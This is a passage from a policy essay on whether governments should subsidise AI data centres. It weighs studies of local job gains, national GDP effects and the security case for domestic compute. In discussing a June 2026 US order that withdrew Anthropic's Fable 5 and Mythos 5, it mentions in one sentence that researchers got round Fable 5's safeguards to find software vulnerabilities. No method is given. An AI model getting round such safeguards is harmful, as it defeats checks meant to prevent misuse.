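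Agglomeration could raise the national gain, since firms in a growing cluster become more productive. But if firms or workers leave another cluster to join it, the cluster they leave becomes less productive. In 2014, Patrick Kline and Moretti studied this problem in the case of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American programme of dams and roads that began in the 1930s. They found that the infrastructure itself raised national productivity by enough to cover its cost, but that losses in the rest of the country offset the agglomeration gains in the valley.

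A separate argument concerns the "good jobs" externality, meaning the wider benefits that secure, well-paid work can bring to a town, such as less crime and addiction. An employer has no reason to count these benefits when deciding how many people to hire, so it hires too few. This argument supports subsidising data centres only if they create a substantial number of good jobs for people who would not otherwise have them.

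Because data centres create few permanent jobs, the external benefit of those jobs is small. If a one-gigawatt campus led to 200 lasting local jobs, each worth $50,000 a year to people other than the worker and the employer, the external benefit would be $10 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that such a campus costs $8.5 billion a year, so the good-jobs argument would justify a subsidy of about 0.1% of the cost. The argument would be much stronger if data centres led to thousands of jobs in other local firms.

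### Twenty-five years of county data

Alvarez and colleagues compare about 3,100 American counties between 1995 and 2020. They measure data centre activity by revenue, using a commercial database of individual facilities. Even by 2020, only 7.6% of counties had a data centre.

A simple comparison would attribute to data centres some growth that was coming anyway, as with Public First's British estimate. Alvarez and colleagues address this with instruments, which are factors that influence how much data centre activity a county gets but affect its economy in no other way. If counties with a high value of the instrument grow faster, data centres must be the reason.

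The version of May 2026 has two instruments. The first multiplies a county's closeness to a long-distance fibre node by the growth of data centre revenue in China. The second takes the county's share of all college-educated people in American cities in 1980, and multiplies it by revenue growth in the rest of the world outside the United States and China. Foreign growth stands in for worldwide demand, which no single American county could have caused. Economists call this a shift-share design, in which the foreign growth is the shift and the county's earlier characteristic is the share. In simplified notation, the calculation has two steps:

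R<sub>c</sub> = π<sub>1</sub>(F<sub>c</sub> × G<sub>China</sub>) + π<sub>2</sub>(U<sub>c</sub> × G<sub>world</sub>)

Y<sub>c</sub> = β × R<sub>c</sub> + other influences

The first step predicts growth in data centre revenue, R, in county *c* from the county's closeness to fibre, F, and its share of urban graduates, U. The second step compares that prediction with the change in an outcome, Y, such as employment. The effect of data centres on Y is β.

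The table gives the estimated effects by 2020. Each is the approximate change associated with cumulative revenue about 2.7 times as high (an increase of one in its natural logarithm). The right-hand column compares counties only with others in the same state.

| Outcome | All counties | Within the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +3.9% | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Data-processing employment | +29.4% | +24.6% |
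| Construction employment | +7.1% | +0.3% (not significant) |
| Number of business establishments | +6.2% | +6.3% |
| Residents' income, from tax returns | +8.2% | +6.7% |
| Residents' wages, from tax returns | +5.9% | +5.6% |
| Employers' total payroll | +1.7% (not significant) | +2.0% (not significant) |
| House prices, relative to their 1995 level | +17.7% | +13.6% |

Construction jobs rose most in the early years, as expected if they come from building the sites. The estimated effect on total employment is 6.3% by 2010, 1.4% (not significant) by 2015, and 3.9% by 2020, which is odd for a benefit that should build up over time.

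The share of urban graduates is a doubtful instrument. It is a share of the national total, so it is highest in large cities with many educated people, such as Los Angeles or Chicago. Such cities had other reasons to do well after 1995, as finance, software and professional services grew there and house prices rose where many well-paid people competed for scarce homes. Using the instrument would mean attributing some of this growth to data centres.

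Multiplying by foreign growth does not remove the problem. Within any one period, every county's share is multiplied by the same number, so the comparison between counties depends only on the share. The graduate share is also the statistically stronger predictor in the equation for revenue growth to 2020. Its coefficient is 40 times its standard error, against 8 times for closeness to fibre.

Another set of results in the same paper suggests that the problem is serious. When Alvarez and colleagues replace revenue with an indicator of whether a county ever had a data centre, the estimated effect on total employment is 0.175 in logarithms, or about 19%. A few data centres with a few dozen staff each could hardly have raised employment that much, so the estimate looks more like the difference between prosperous cities and other places.

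Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced the instruments. The revised version combines the growth of large facilities abroad with historical points of access to the network and terrain that made long-distance fibre routes cheap to build, often along railway lines. The new instrument does not systematically predict how counties fared before data centres spread, which is evidence that it doesn't just reflect places that always grew fast. The effects on total employment, establishments and wages are still positive, and the effect on payroll is now positive too. Some doubt remains because flat land beside a railway also suits warehouses, which multiplied over the same years.

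The outcome data in the May version also end in 2020, before the chatbot boom. AI campuses are far larger than earlier data centres, and more of their cost goes on imported chips, so the local effect per dollar invested could well be smaller.

### Host counties and their near twins

Bahar and Wright use a different method. In May 2026 they reported sizeable job gains, which attracted attention, but they have since revised their results sharply. The two sets of results show how much the estimates depend on the choice of comparison.

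The May version dates the opening of about 770 facilities, mainly from the edit history of OpenStreetMap, a public map on which volunteers add buildings as they appear. It covers 93 counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024, and leaves out established clusters such as Northern Virginia. For each host county, Bahar and Wright built a synthetic control, a weighted average of counties without a large data centre. They chose the weights so that the average followed the same path of employment as the host before the opening. The estimated effect in year *t* is the gap that opens up afterwards:

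gap<sub>t</sub> = ln E<sub>host,t</sub> − Σ w<sub>j</sub> ln E<sub>j,t</sub>

Here E is employment, *j* indexes the comparison counties and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight on county *j*. The weights are non-negative and add up to one.

Six years after a data centre opened, private employment was 4.2% higher in the host counties than in their synthetic twins. Employment was 22% higher in the information sector, which includes telecommunications, publishing and data processing, and 11% higher in construction. The median host county gained about 4,400 jobs relative to its synthetic twin, about 500 of them in the information sector. Weekly wages were about 3% higher. The employment data end in 2024, so the six-year results come only from data centres that opened by 2018.

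#### Hyperscale and colocation counties

The gain in information jobs averaged 43% in counties with only hyperscale data centres, while counties with only colocation facilities saw no significant change. The percentage is large partly because hyperscale operators choose small counties. The median hyperscale county had 36,000 private jobs, compared with 366,000 in the median colocation county, and a 43% gain there was only about 290 information jobs. Bahar and Wright still found a gap of 36 percentage points between the two types when they compared counties of similar size.

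They first suggested that hyperscale operators bring a network of local suppliers with them, such as fibre contractors and network management firms. *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), a follow-up note published a week later, weakened that explanation. Telecommunications, the sector where such suppliers would appear, grew by similar amounts in both kinds of county (46% and 36%). The difference between the counties came mainly from a category that includes web search and internet publishing. Bahar and Wright therefore propose that internet companies move close to the computing they use, which would mean that customers, rather than suppliers, cluster around data centres.

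Job advertisements lend this some support. After a hyperscale site opened, advertisements from other data centre and cloud companies within 5 km nearly tripled, compared with the area 25 to 50 km away. Advertisements from pharmaceutical researchers, who have no special need to be near servers, didn't change. But the first result is based on 17 data centres. Advertisements from streaming and media companies more than doubled at 5 to 10 km but fell by 27% within 5 km, which is hard to explain if these companies want to be near the servers. In the county data, the pattern also reverses among sites that opened after 2016, though there are only 15 of them.

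#### Tests for displacement

Bahar and Wright found that counties hosting hyperscale data centres did not gain jobs at their neighbours' expense. In 155 bordering counties, employment rose by 1.1% to 1.4% in the first three years and was back to normal by the sixth. In commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work, employment was 1.7% higher after six years. Commuting zones in the sample have on average more than twice as many jobs as host counties, so this is roughly the same number of jobs as the 4.2% gain in the host county.

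These tests are evidence against displacement within a commuting area, but they can't detect an electrician who comes from another state to work on a data centre, or a software company that would otherwise have expanded in a city 500 km away. Bahar and Wright acknowledge this gap, and also that they can't tell whether subsidised data centres would have been built somewhere else anyway.

#### A failed placebo test

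As a check, Bahar and Wright also used their own instrument, which multiplied the number of high-voltage substations in a county by the growth of data centres in other states. Data centres need strong grid connections, so counties with many substations should attract more of them. Like the main method, the instrument gave positive effects on employment.

Bahar and Wright then ran a placebo test, applying the instrument to industries that data centres should hardly affect. Retail, agriculture and health care passed, but there were large apparent gains in manufacturing and finance, and a weaker result in hotels and restaurants. Spending by data centre workers might explain the gains in restaurants, but it is much harder to see why data centres would increase manufacturing. It is more likely that counties with strong grids were growing for other reasons, and Bahar and Wright stopped treating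 the instrument as evidence of cause.

Another check was inconclusive. The researchers gave 300 counties without data centres an imaginary opening date and calculated a gap for each. After six years, 63% of these counties had a gap in total employment at least as large as the average for counties with data centres. The test is severe because it compares an average across many counties with single counties, which fluctuate more. Still, a 4% gain in any one county could easily be due to chance.

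The number of jobs is also hard to believe. Across all host counties, the medians are two facilities and 4,400 extra jobs. If each facility has 125 staff, as Bahar and Wright assume, each data centre job would have brought about 17 others. Their own multiplier of 2.3, which is close to Moretti's figures, is for the median hyperscale county, which they assume has four facilities.

#### The revised results

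Bahar and Wright have since doubled their sample to about 1,500 facilities. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, which summarises the new work, they now compare places that got a data centre with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled it. This comes close to the runner-up method, because both groups had attracted a developer and so should have had similar prospects. That matters because data centre counties were already growing faster than others before the facilities arrived.

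Employment still rises, by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications over the first decade, though the telecommunications gain is confined to hyperscale counties. In a typical county this amounts to only 100 to 200 jobs. Wages do not change, and house prices rise by 2% to 5%. The new jobs figure is far below the earlier one of 4,400, although the two are not exactly comparable, because the earlier figure covered the whole private economy and the new one appears to cover only the two sectors.

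The new figure fits what economists know about multipliers. With Moretti's multiplier of 1.6 additional local jobs per post, a data centre with 50 permanent posts would give a county a total of 130 jobs. The new figure is also far too small to support the good-jobs argument, particularly if wages don't rise. Someone who already has a job and rents a home would be slightly worse off.

The cancelled projects are an imperfect comparison. There are only 52, and developers may have pulled out because a local economy was weakening, which would make the estimate too high. If they pulled out because a booming area had run short of power or residents objected, the estimate could be too low. Site Selection, a trade magazine, treats it as an open question how much of the growth near hyperscale sites the data centres cause.

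### Why the estimates differ

Two other American studies found different results. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compares counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9% in the first three years and by about 3.5% in the longer term. Wages rose by 5% and household income by 1.9%. Nearly all of the gain was in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1%. Jobs and wages barely grew in less populous counties. Hicks studied only Texas and, according to Bahar and Wright's summary, found no detectable change in total employment, though professional and technical services may have gained some jobs near the largest sites.

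Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. In Bahar and Wright's May data, an ordinary before-and-after comparison with all other counties gave an employment effect of 15%. Matching each host county to a synthetic counterpart reduced this to 4%, and the comparison with cancelled projects left a gain of perhaps a few hundred jobs. Each step removed growth that would probably have happened without the data centre. Yue and Zeng compared host counties with similar ones, but Alvarez and colleagues object that where data centres arrive depends on counties' expected growth. A county that a developer picks may have prospects that don't show in its past figures.

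Job gains are also harder to detect in larger counties. In a county with 366,000 jobs, 200 more is an increase of 0.05%, too small to distinguish from normal yearly fluctuations. Even in a county with 36,000 jobs, it is only about 0.5%. Hicks's finding of no measurable effect is therefore compatible with Bahar and Wright's revised estimate. A gain of 3.5% in a county with 100,000 jobs would mean 3,500 more jobs, so Yue and Zeng's results would need a much larger multiplier than other research supports.

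According to Georgia Tech, where both work, Yue and Zeng attribute the gap between cities and rural areas to agglomeration. Metropolitan areas already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data centre needs, so more of its spending stays in the county, while operators in rural counties bring in specialists from elsewhere. This is plausible, but cities also attract a different kind of facility. Rice Business' *What really drives data center location decisions* describes research showing that third-party (colocation) data centres, which serve many customers, gather in dense urban markets, while cloud companies build very large (hyperscale) sites in less populated regions with cheap land and power. Comparing cities with rural areas therefore partly means comparing colocation with hyperscale, and thriving urban markets with places that offered little except land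 and electricity.

The May version of Bahar and Wright reports larger gains in "rural" counties (5.6%) than in urban ones (3.3%), but it uses "rural" for the smaller half of its host counties. The paper's figures suggest that the median host had around 100,000 private jobs, so many of these "rural" places were towns or small cities. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Yue and Zeng.

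Findings on house prices differ between studies for a similar reason. Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, compared homes in Virginia and Texas within 1.5 miles of a new data centre with homes 5 to 10 miles away, and found no average difference. This suggests that buyers on average neither pay extra to live beside a data centre nor demand a discount. The other studies measure whether prices rose across the whole county, which Liu's comparison would not detect because prices would rise in both groups.

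The revised estimate of 100 to 200 jobs seems the best guide for a county considering a data centre today. It comes from the most convincing comparison and is consistent with the number of people who work in these buildings. A dense metropolitan area with many suppliers may gain somewhat more jobs.

### What the whole country gains

A comparison between counties cannot show whether the country gains overall. It measures how much better host counties did than others, so it doesn't capture anything that affects all counties equally. If data centres raised interest rates for builders everywhere, employment would fall in the comparison counties too, and the host counties would look more successful than they were. If data centres made computing cheaper for the whole country, the comparison would miss that benefit.

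Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, looks instead at the whole American economy in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened if spending on data centres had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending on buildings, computers and communications equipment had reached 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

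Imports account for most of the difference. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes abroad, including nearly 90% of what companies spend on computers but only about 10% of construction. Imported equipment counts as investment, but the national accounts subtract it as imports because another country produced it. Of the 1.3%, about one percentage point went to foreign equipment and about 0.3 points stayed in the United States. Trade data suggest that the import share could be higher. Monroe (2026), in *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses’ import growth in 2025*, also finds that AI-related goods account for most of the recent growth in the inputs American companies import.

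The estimate depends on one model, as Furman points out. It covers only the effect of the spending and leaves out whatever the new computing adds to productivity, so it does not measure what data centres are worth. Any such gain is still hard to see in national figures. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far.

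The extra 0.3% of GDP is not a net gain either. The American economy was already close to full employment, so much of the new demand had to compete with other demand for workers and materials. In Furman's model, the central bank raises interest rates in response, which discourages house building and other investment. Private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, after allowing for building costs, factory construction fell by 22%, and office and warehouse construction each fell by 13%. These declines may have other causes, but they are what one would expect if data centres were taking electricians, steel and finance from other projects. Carollo and colleagues also report higher prices for inputs such as memory chips, which other buyers must also pay.

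Building a data centre would bring a larger national gain in a recession, because more of the construction workers would otherwise be idle. But a government that wanted to put idle builders to work would get more from almost any project with a smaller import bill. Most of the money spent on repairing schools or laying power lines goes to local workers, whereas in most countries the bulk of the cost of an AI campus goes on imported equipment.

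## Dependence on foreign compute as a security externality

Some governments want data centres at home mainly as protection in case foreign suppliers stop serving them. Juhász and colleagues count this kind of protection as an externality, with rare earths and semiconductors as their examples. A firm that switches from a foreign supplier to a domestic one makes the whole country slightly less vulnerable, but it gets only a small part of that benefit and so has little reason to pay extra.

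Applied to compute, the argument has five premises:

1. A foreign government or company may cut off the supply of compute, or threaten to.
2. The country as a whole would lose more than the affected customers.
3. Customers therefore spend too little on protecting themselves.
4. Data centres on home soil reduce the loss.
5. They do so more cheaply than other kinds of protection.

A subsidy for domestic compute needs all five. Supporters mostly talk about the risk of a cut-off, which is the easiest premise to defend.

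### How compute differs from rare earths and chips

Manufacturers need rare earth metals for strong magnets, among other things. China refines most of the world's supply, and in 2025 it began to require export licences for several of these metals. A domestic refinery directly addresses the risk that China could withhold them, because it produces the same metals. Governments and manufacturers can also stockpile them.

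AEI's *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy* ranks semiconductors among the strongest national security cases for intervention because weapons and consumer goods both need them and the United States depends on a vulnerable supplier in Taiwan. It also warns that advocates tend to overstate the importance of their own industries. A domestic factory that makes slightly older chips is an imperfect substitute, though such chips still work in cars and missiles. According to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*, the United States is spending nearly $12 billion on a TSMC plant in Arizona whose chips will be a generation behind those made in Taiwan.

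Leicht points out that a country can store gas for the winter but can't stockpile the output of an AI model, so any interruption hurts immediately. That makes dependence on foreign compute more dangerous than dependence on foreign gas. But Leicht concludes that even a country that ran all its AI at home would gain only a little independence, because it would still have to import chips and models. These are the things a foreign government can most easily withhold.

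The chips last for several years, so a country that owns some can keep using them after imports stop. A data centre is therefore a kind of stockpile, though it loses value quickly.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either version. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic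 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that the company trained a new filter to block the technique. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

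The episode shows that the United States is able and willing to cut off users in allied countries without notice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the United States also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes two older cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council nevertheless thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as cloud hosting is unlikely.

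Domestic servers would not have protected users from the June withdrawal of Fable 5, because the model's developer controlled access to it. A French company using the model on machines near Paris would have lost it at the same moment as a competitor using machines in Virginia. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls the withdrawal the entire case for sovereign AI, because anyone who rents AI from abroad lets someone else control the off switch. But the French AI and Digital Council, which wants Europe to have far more compute, accepts that hosting data and compute in France would not prevent such a "kill switch".

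Nobody ran short of compute in June either. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could turn to its competitors. A domestic data centre would have helped only users who had an equally good model to run on it, and they could have run that model on chips abroad. Fable 5 had been on sale for just three days, so few services can have depended on it. The episode gives governments good reason to worry about access to models, but little evidence of how likely they are to lose access to compute.

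### Losses beyond the customer

If foreign compute is cut off, the external loss is likely to come mainly from a fairly small number of critical services. A hospital that can no longer use its software to read scans loses some income, but its patients lose more. If a payment company can no longer screen for fraud, it loses its fees while thousands of shops lose sales. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned against depending on others for the technology behind hospitals and energy grids. An advertising agency that can't generate images, by contrast, bears most of the loss itself.

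A threat to cut off a country's access to computing can do harm even if nobody carries it out. A government that fears losing access may give way in a trade dispute or over defence, and the concession affects the whole population. No company would consider that harm when choosing a cloud provider, since its own contract makes almost no difference to the country's exposure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the danger as countries remaining formally sovereign but losing practical control over systems they depend on.

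Alderson replies that a country cut off from the leading AI models would almost certainly have lost most other American cloud services, including email and much of its card payment system, and that those losses would do more harm than losing the AI models. He wrote about Britain, but the point applies to most of Europe, and it suggests that countries should protect ordinary cloud services before building AI campuses. The June order weakens his argument, though, because the United States withdrew two AI models and left everything else running.

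The evidence is mixed on whether customers protect themselves too little. Many European companies still choose American suppliers. The French defence company Thales, for example, signed a partnership with Google Cloud in May 2026 (Raconteur, *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*). But surveys suggest that many want alternatives. In a Gartner survey, 61% of 241 Western European chief information officers said they would move towards local cloud providers because of geopolitics, and in an Accenture survey, 62% of European organisations were looking for sovereign services (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

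Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Survey respondents can say they plan to switch without committing to it, and a company that stays with an American supplier may have weighed the risk correctly, particularly if its failure would harm few other people. The theoretical support for this premise is stronger. Customers have no reason to insure against losses that fall on others, and those who expect a government rescue may not even insure fully against their own.

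Governments are a special case because they can take national security into account whenever they buy. A critic quoted in TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* complains that the British government sends 90% of its cloud spending to American hyperscale operators. If that share is too high, the government can change its own contracts without subsidising data centres.

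### Who controls a data centre at home

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), distinguish three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They studied nine large public cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe that together hold about 70% of the world market.

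These companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centres, and 132 of them offered AI chips. Those 132 were in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass a stricter test that also requires domestic ownership, and most of the chips come from one American company, Nvidia. The census leaves out small local providers. It also doesn't show how many chips each region has, a weakness Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins acknowledged when they first used the method in *Compute North vs. Compute South*.

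The level that matters depends on what goes wrong. The table compares a foreign-operated data centre with a domestically operated one in the same country.

| Event | Foreign operator | Domestic operator |
|---|---|---|
| War or damaged cables cut the country's links abroad | Keeps running if it doesn't need control systems abroad | Keeps running |
| A foreign government orders its cloud companies to stop serving the country | Stops | Keeps running |
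| A foreign government orders a developer to withdraw a model | Loses that model | Loses that model |
| A foreign government bans exports of new chips | Existing chips keep working | Existing chips keep working |

Having data centres within its borders alone protects a country mainly against physical disruption, though it also helps the government enforce its own rules. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state can impose rules more easily on computing within its borders than on machines abroad, where another state may contest its authority. For instance, it can require checks when a developer brings data and algorithms to a domestic data centre. But the power to regulate a company does not guarantee that the company will keep providing a service.

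#### A review of 775 data centre projects

Most compute outside the United States may well have a foreign operator, which is the weaker position. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centre projects in 123 countries in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*. They used the AI search tool Perplexity to ask whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", followed up with ordinary searches, and checked all entries by hand. The projects include supercomputers and clouds as well as data centres, and some were only plans when the search ended in the third quarter of 2024. They total about $360 billion of investment.

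The review classifies projects by operator, the company that runs the site or provides its cloud service, which isn't always the owner. Because few projects publish how many chips they have, Richardson and colleagues use investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
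| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | close to 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

If every unidentified operator in the last row were domestic, the domestic share of investment would be 47%, about the same as the American share. If they were all American, the American share would be 84%. The review's search terms probably favoured projects that governments had promoted as sovereign, and little public information exists about Chinese sites. The review also misses the announcements of 2025 and 2026. It still gives good reason to doubt that a project described as sovereign is under domestic control.

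American companies had some role, such as operator, funder or hardware supplier, in 93% of AI investment by value. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics processors used American-designed ones.

Richardson and colleagues argue that American operators give the American government a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for claiming authority over a site abroad. American law can already require companies to hand over data they store abroad. They estimate that the government could make such a claim over about 76% of the world's compute: the 54% located in the United States plus 48% of the remainder. They stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

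They conclude that building data centres locally doesn't guarantee a host government sovereignty if foreign companies run the sites. They don't recommend excluding foreign operators, since a data centre built quickly under partly foreign authority may be worth more to a country than a slow or failed domestic one. About 12% of the projects had reported serious setbacks. A government may also do better to spend its money on AI applications or worker training.

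Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" products that promise more local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of a customer's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it. Similarly, encryption can prevent a foreign government from reading a hospital's records, but it can't keep the hospital's software running if service is cut off.

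The security argument is strongest in the United States, where the operators, chip designers and leading model developers are mostly American. CSIS argues that domestic data centres reduce American reliance on foreign infrastructure and keep critical AI under American jurisdiction. Both points are correct, but the United States already has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so subsidising another data-centre campus would add little security. The country's more serious foreign dependence is on Taiwanese chip factories.

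### Other ways to insure

Countries can reduce the same risks without subsidising large data centres. The alternatives protect against different risks, so how they compare with subsidies depends on which risk a government wants to reduce.

A long-term contract is the obvious protection against a shortage, and Alderson prefers it to hosting. A host government could reply that it can pass a law to put domestic users first in an emergency, which it couldn't do with machines in Texas. Neither contracts nor hosting gives much protection against an order from the operator's home government, and Anthropic's customers lost access in June despite having contracts.

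**Capacity in allied countries** spreads the risk. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries identify where they depend on others, diversify their suppliers and adopt technical standards that make it easy to move work from one supplier to another. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that smaller powers pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible, without trying to produce everything themselves. Both would let countries build where power is cheap and permits are quick. But American-run data centres in Norway, Spain and Canada would all be subject to the same order from Washington, so a country that wants to diversify has to consider who operates the data centres as well as where they are.

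A small domestic reserve makes the most sense for services whose failure would harm many people besides the customer. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists military and strategic communications among the effective uses of publicly owned compute. Even Leicht and Alderson accept some domestic compute for sensitive work.

The European Union's proposals come close to this approach. They sort cloud services into four tiers by how sensitive the work is, as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying* explains. Fortune reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty, and presents this as a weakness. That share could be about right if the external losses come from a small number of critical services.

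Access to model weights is the best protection against a repeat of what happened in June. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish their weights, and a government can't recall a copy that is already on someone else's disk. Brookings suggests keeping such open-weight models as a fallback, stockpiling AI chips and using software that can move easily between suppliers, but it considers these measures partial. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips and will still depend on American export policy for its hardware.

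An open-weight model is probably good enough to read scans or plan hospital rotas during a crisis, but it may not be enough where an opponent has a better one. The French council is particularly worried about losing access to the latest cybersecurity models, since attackers may be using equally capable ones. Only a leading model of its own would fully protect a country from such a loss of access. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a coalition of countries would need roughly $500 billion over four years to build one, including $275 billion to $300 billion for computing. He dismisses less ambitious plans for full sovereignty as "theatre", but thinks secure access agreements with the United States are a better first choice than building a model.

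### An insurance calculation

A government can compare these options in the way a household thinks about insurance. The expected benefit in a year is

p × X × s

where p is the chance of a cut-off during the year, X is the extra national loss (beyond what the customers themselves lose) and s is the share of that loss that the measure would prevent. The measure is worth paying for if the result is greater than K, its extra yearly cost compared with buying the same computing abroad.

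All the values of p, X and s below are illustrative, since nobody has good estimates of them. The example assumes a 2% chance each year of a serious cut-off, which would cost the country $20 billion beyond customers' own losses. The premium for a large campus of one gigawatt is about $1.1 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's cost of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt and DSIT's costs, which are 13% higher for London than for Virginia. The reserve in the table has 50 megawatts for hospitals, defence and power grids, and costs 30% more than computing abroad because it is small and secure.

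| Measure | Share of loss prevented (s) | Expected yearly benefit | Yearly premium (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW campus, foreign operator | 10% | $40 million | $1.1 billion |
| 1 GW campus, domestic operator, stored open-weight models | 50% | $200 million | $1.1 billion |
| 50 MW reserve, stored open-weight models | 40% | $160 million | $130 million |

Unlike the campuses, the reserve is worth its cost, but this result assumes that a few critical services account for much of the external loss. If the loss were spread evenly over the economy, a 50-megawatt reserve would prevent very little of it. A country that already has the reserve should count only the further loss that a campus would prevent, which in this example is 10% of the total, or $40 million a year.

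The domestically operated campus would pay for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off were 11%, or if the extra loss were $110 billion, nearly 3% of Britain's annual output. Someone who expects AI to run most of the economy within a few years could reasonably believe the loss would be that large. Much more domestic compute would then be justified, but only if a foreign government couldn't shut down its operator or models.

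Two things could raise the benefit. People commonly pay more for insurance than their expected loss, because a disaster hurts more than a steady premium. Counting every dollar of loss double would raise the domestic campus's benefit to $400 million. A fallback may also make a threat less tempting. If it reduces the chance of a cut-off from p to q, the expected benefit becomes

pX − qX(1 − s)

With q at 1%, the figure is $300 million instead of $200 million. Both adjustments together give $600 million, still well below the premium.

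### Bargaining power from hosting

Supporters also hope that hosting data centres will give a country influence. The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* argues that countries able to "deliver and direct" world-class compute will shape the future of AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same argument for democracies as a group, saying that host countries will help decide who controls AI, what values it contains and how people use it. They want democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, but advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend public money on a lucrative industry.

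If hosting data centres gives a country influence over others, that influence is an externality, because the whole country benefits and the data centres' owners can't charge for it. The influence also depends on where the machines are. ITPro quotes Lehdonvirta comparing it with the influence of oil producers, who control access to something others need.

Leicht compares compute with oil and finds that few countries have a large enough share to hold similar market power. A major oil power has around 5% of world production. In 2025, he thought the United Arab Emirates might reach 5–10% of the world's compute if everything went well, while the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects together would amount to perhaps 2% in early 2027. A country with less than about 5% can't do much to the world price by holding back supply.

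The World Economic Forum article argues that influence comes from being hard to replace. The Netherlands has influence because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Compute is much easier to replace, since an operator can often move a chatbot's work from Spain to Norway within seconds. A large training campus is harder to replace at short notice, so a country that hosts one may have some leverage over the company that uses it.

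A host would also need a credible threat. Alderson explains that seizing a data centre would achieve little, because the developer could erase its models remotely and any that survived would soon be out of date. But a government could have leverage without using the machines, because it could cut off their electricity. The French council accepts that hosting may help in negotiations with the United States, and in practice the leverage is probably limited to that.

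Whether it would have helped in June depends on why the United States acted. The French council sees the order as part of a deliberate strategy to keep advanced AI from foreign rivals, especially China. Leicht thinks the administration was dealing with a domestic cybersecurity concern and used export controls because they were the quickest tool, without seriously considering the effect on allies. If he is right, a few more data centres in Europe would have made no difference.

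Using the leverage would also make it more expensive to attract data centres, because a company that expects its host to cut the power during a dispute will ask for a larger subsidy or build elsewhere. The host can reassure investors by promising never to interfere, but the more binding the promise, the less bargaining power the host gets from the data centre.

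## Costs imposed on neighbours, power customers and the climate

Even under generous assumptions about security, the benefit of a large domestic campus was smaller than its premium. Data centres also impose costs on people outside the transaction, and a government has to subtract these from the benefits before deciding whether a subsidy is worthwhile.

### When damage outweighs the benefit

Suppose again that a data centre would cost 100, that its investor expects revenue of 95 and that other people would gain 10. If the power stations that supply it also do 8 of damage to people's health, its total benefit falls from 105 to 97 and the project is no longer worth its cost. With B for the external benefit and D for the external damage, the condition for support becomes

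R < C < R + B − D

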